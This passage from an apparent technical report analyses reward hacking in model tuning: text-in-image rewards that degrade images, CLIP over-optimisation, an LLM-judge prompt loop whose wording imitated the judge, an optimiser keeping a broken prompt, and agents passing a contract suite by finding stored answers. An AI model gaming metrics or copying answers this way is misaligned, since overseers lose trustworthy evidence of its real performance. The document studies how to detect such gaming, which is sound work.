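| Text reward alone | 0.93 | 0.52 | 4.67 | 0.61 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| With an ordinary KL penalty | 0.86 | 0.64 | 5.08 | 0.90 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| With GARDO | 0.92 | 0.65 | 5.07 | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 |

Training on the text reward alone greatly improved the lettering, but every other score fell. The images were noisy, with blurred backgrounds. The sign still had the right words, so the task was done in a narrow sense, and a pass-or-fail judge that looked only at the text would find few failures.

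These figures are averages, so they can't be used to calculate the failure rate among outputs whose reward rose. The fall in GenEval does give a lower limit on one kind of loss. If the score is read as the share of correct images, the tuned model lost at least 11 of every 63 that the original got right, or 17 per cent. But GenEval's prompts ask for objects in certain numbers and positions, and the text reward doesn't apply to them because they request no text. Those losses are side effects of training and could not be proxy gains.

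The GARDO method uses a check on individual images that resembles the paired metric. For each image, it takes the share of the batch that the image beats on the proxy and subtracts the average share it beats on two other scores. With text accuracy as the proxy, an image that beats 95 per cent of the batch on it, but only 10 and 20 per cent on the other two scores, has a difference of $0.95-0.15=0.80$. The method applies a KL penalty only to the images with the largest differences, about a tenth of the total. Because the check compares an image with others from the same stage of training and not with a baseline image, it can flag a suspicious score but can't show whether the image got worse.

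GARDO used the aesthetic score and ImageReward as its two extra scores in training, so they are no longer fully independent measures of the models trained with it. HPSv3 was not used in training and stayed near its starting value, which is better evidence that the method worked. An ordinary KL penalty protected quality at least as well in the same number of steps, but the text improved less.

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* compares each image with a baseline image. It defines the Joint Domination Rate as the share of images that beat the baseline on every score, and the Joint Collapse Rate as the share that do worse on every score. Neither rate counts the typical case of reward hacking, in which an image beats the baseline on the proxy score but does worse on the others.

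Readers can still convert the first rate if the paper also reports how often the proxy rose. Suppose the proxy and a preference score both rise on 48 of 100 images, and the proxy rises on 80 in total. The preference score then fails to rise on 32 of those 80 images, or 40 per cent.

The same paper describes a model trained only on CLIP, a score for how well an image matches its prompt. CLIP predicted people's choices between images only 60 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for the best score tested. After 200 steps, CLIP had risen by 3.4 per cent and two preference scores had hardly moved, so an evaluation at that point would have found little benefit from the gain and almost no harm. After 400 steps, CLIP had risen by 7.3 per cent and the preference scores had fallen by 2.8 and 4.4 per cent.

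### Scores that rose without the work improving

The prompt revision described earlier, which adopted an AI judge's preferred vocabulary, involved no training and no measured decline. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running an automatic loop that rewrites prompts for reviewing contracts, legal compliance and code. In the compliance tasks, the system decides whether a contract clause breaks a rule, marks the relevant words and explains its decision. A language model then judges whether the explanation means the same as a human reviewer's.

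The revision, which Wahi describes in the later framework paper, raised the pass rate for these explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent and left the system's precision unchanged. The judge's pass rate was the proxy, the earlier prompt was the baseline, and precision was the independent measure.

The failure rate among the gains cannot be calculated because the published figures do not show which explanations newly passed or whether they were any good. Precision is the share of flagged clauses that really were defective. It does not measure the quality of explanations, which can become clearer without changing which clauses the system flags. It also leaves out missed defects. The case therefore shows a rise in the proxy score without a measured loss, and the evidence that the explanations did not really improve is mainly Wahi's diagnosis that the new wording imitated the judge. Human reviewers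 could test this by rating old and new explanations without knowing which were which.

The suites with a separate score for explanations are also small, with at most 19 cases each. If the two percentages come from one of these suites, 23.1 per cent can only be 3 of 13, and 80.0 per cent must be 4 of 5, 8 of 10 or 12 of 15. In that case, the number of explanations scored changed between the two runs, and some of the difference may come from a different set of cases. Wahi says that repeating an unchanged run usually moved the result by no more than one case, which is far too little to explain the rise.

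In another of Wahi's cases, the score improved even though the model produced no usable output. A language model was rating code from 1 to 5, and an optimiser was rewriting its instructions to bring the ratings closer to those of human experts. One rewrite replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The model then wrote prose without ratings, and the evaluation program filled in a 3 each time. Since 3 was closer to the human average than the model's usual 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the optimiser kept the broken prompt. Counting unreadable outputs as failures would have exposed this immediately.

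In a third case, agents found a stored copy of the answers and passed all 47 cases in a contract-analysis suite. In a clean run, without that copy, they passed 32 (68.1 per cent). Checking the first run against an answer key would not reveal the other 15 failures, because the copied answers were correct. Those failures appear only when the agents have to work without the stored answers.

### Matching the definition of failure to the case

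| Case | Baseline | Judge | Rate among proxy gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal model, Sahoo and Shenk | Untuned model | Answer key | Not reported; can only be bounded by assuming how often the proxy rose |
| Rewritten instructions, Han and Kim | Original instructions | Fixed rules | New citation faults in at most about 2% |
| Mathematics, format reward only | Untuned model | Answer key | Failure in at least 96% |
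| Whole programs, Zhao and colleagues | None | Hidden tests | Cannot be recovered |
| Faster kernels, same paper | Original kernel | Speed of whole-model training | No real improvement in at least 73.8% |
| Text in images, He and colleagues | Untuned model | Other image scores | Cannot be recovered |
| Contract explanations, Wahi | Earlier prompt | Precision on defects | Cannot be recovered |

The percentages in the last column can't be ranked because they count different things. For the legal and mathematics models, failure is naturally defined as a missing or wrong answer, and the loss rates measure how much of the baseline's success disappeared. The evaluator has to report missing answers separately, since a larger token limit might recover them but would not correct wrong ones.

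An image with accurate lettering but a ruined background needs a graded or pairwise judgement. Text accuracy should still be reported separately, because someone designing a sign might accept a slightly worse background to get correct spelling.

A loss rate of zero would not show whether the higher scores for the kernels and the contract explanations came with any improvement. On pass-or-fail tasks, the evaluator can check this by taking the proxy gains where the baseline failed and counting how many tuned answers still fail. In the invented example with 1,000 prompts, the baseline failed on 280 of the 700 gains, and the tuned model still failed on 170 of those 280. So in 61 per cent of the gains that had room for improvement, the reward rose but the answer still failed. None of those 170 answers counts as a loss, because the baseline had already failed on the same prompts.
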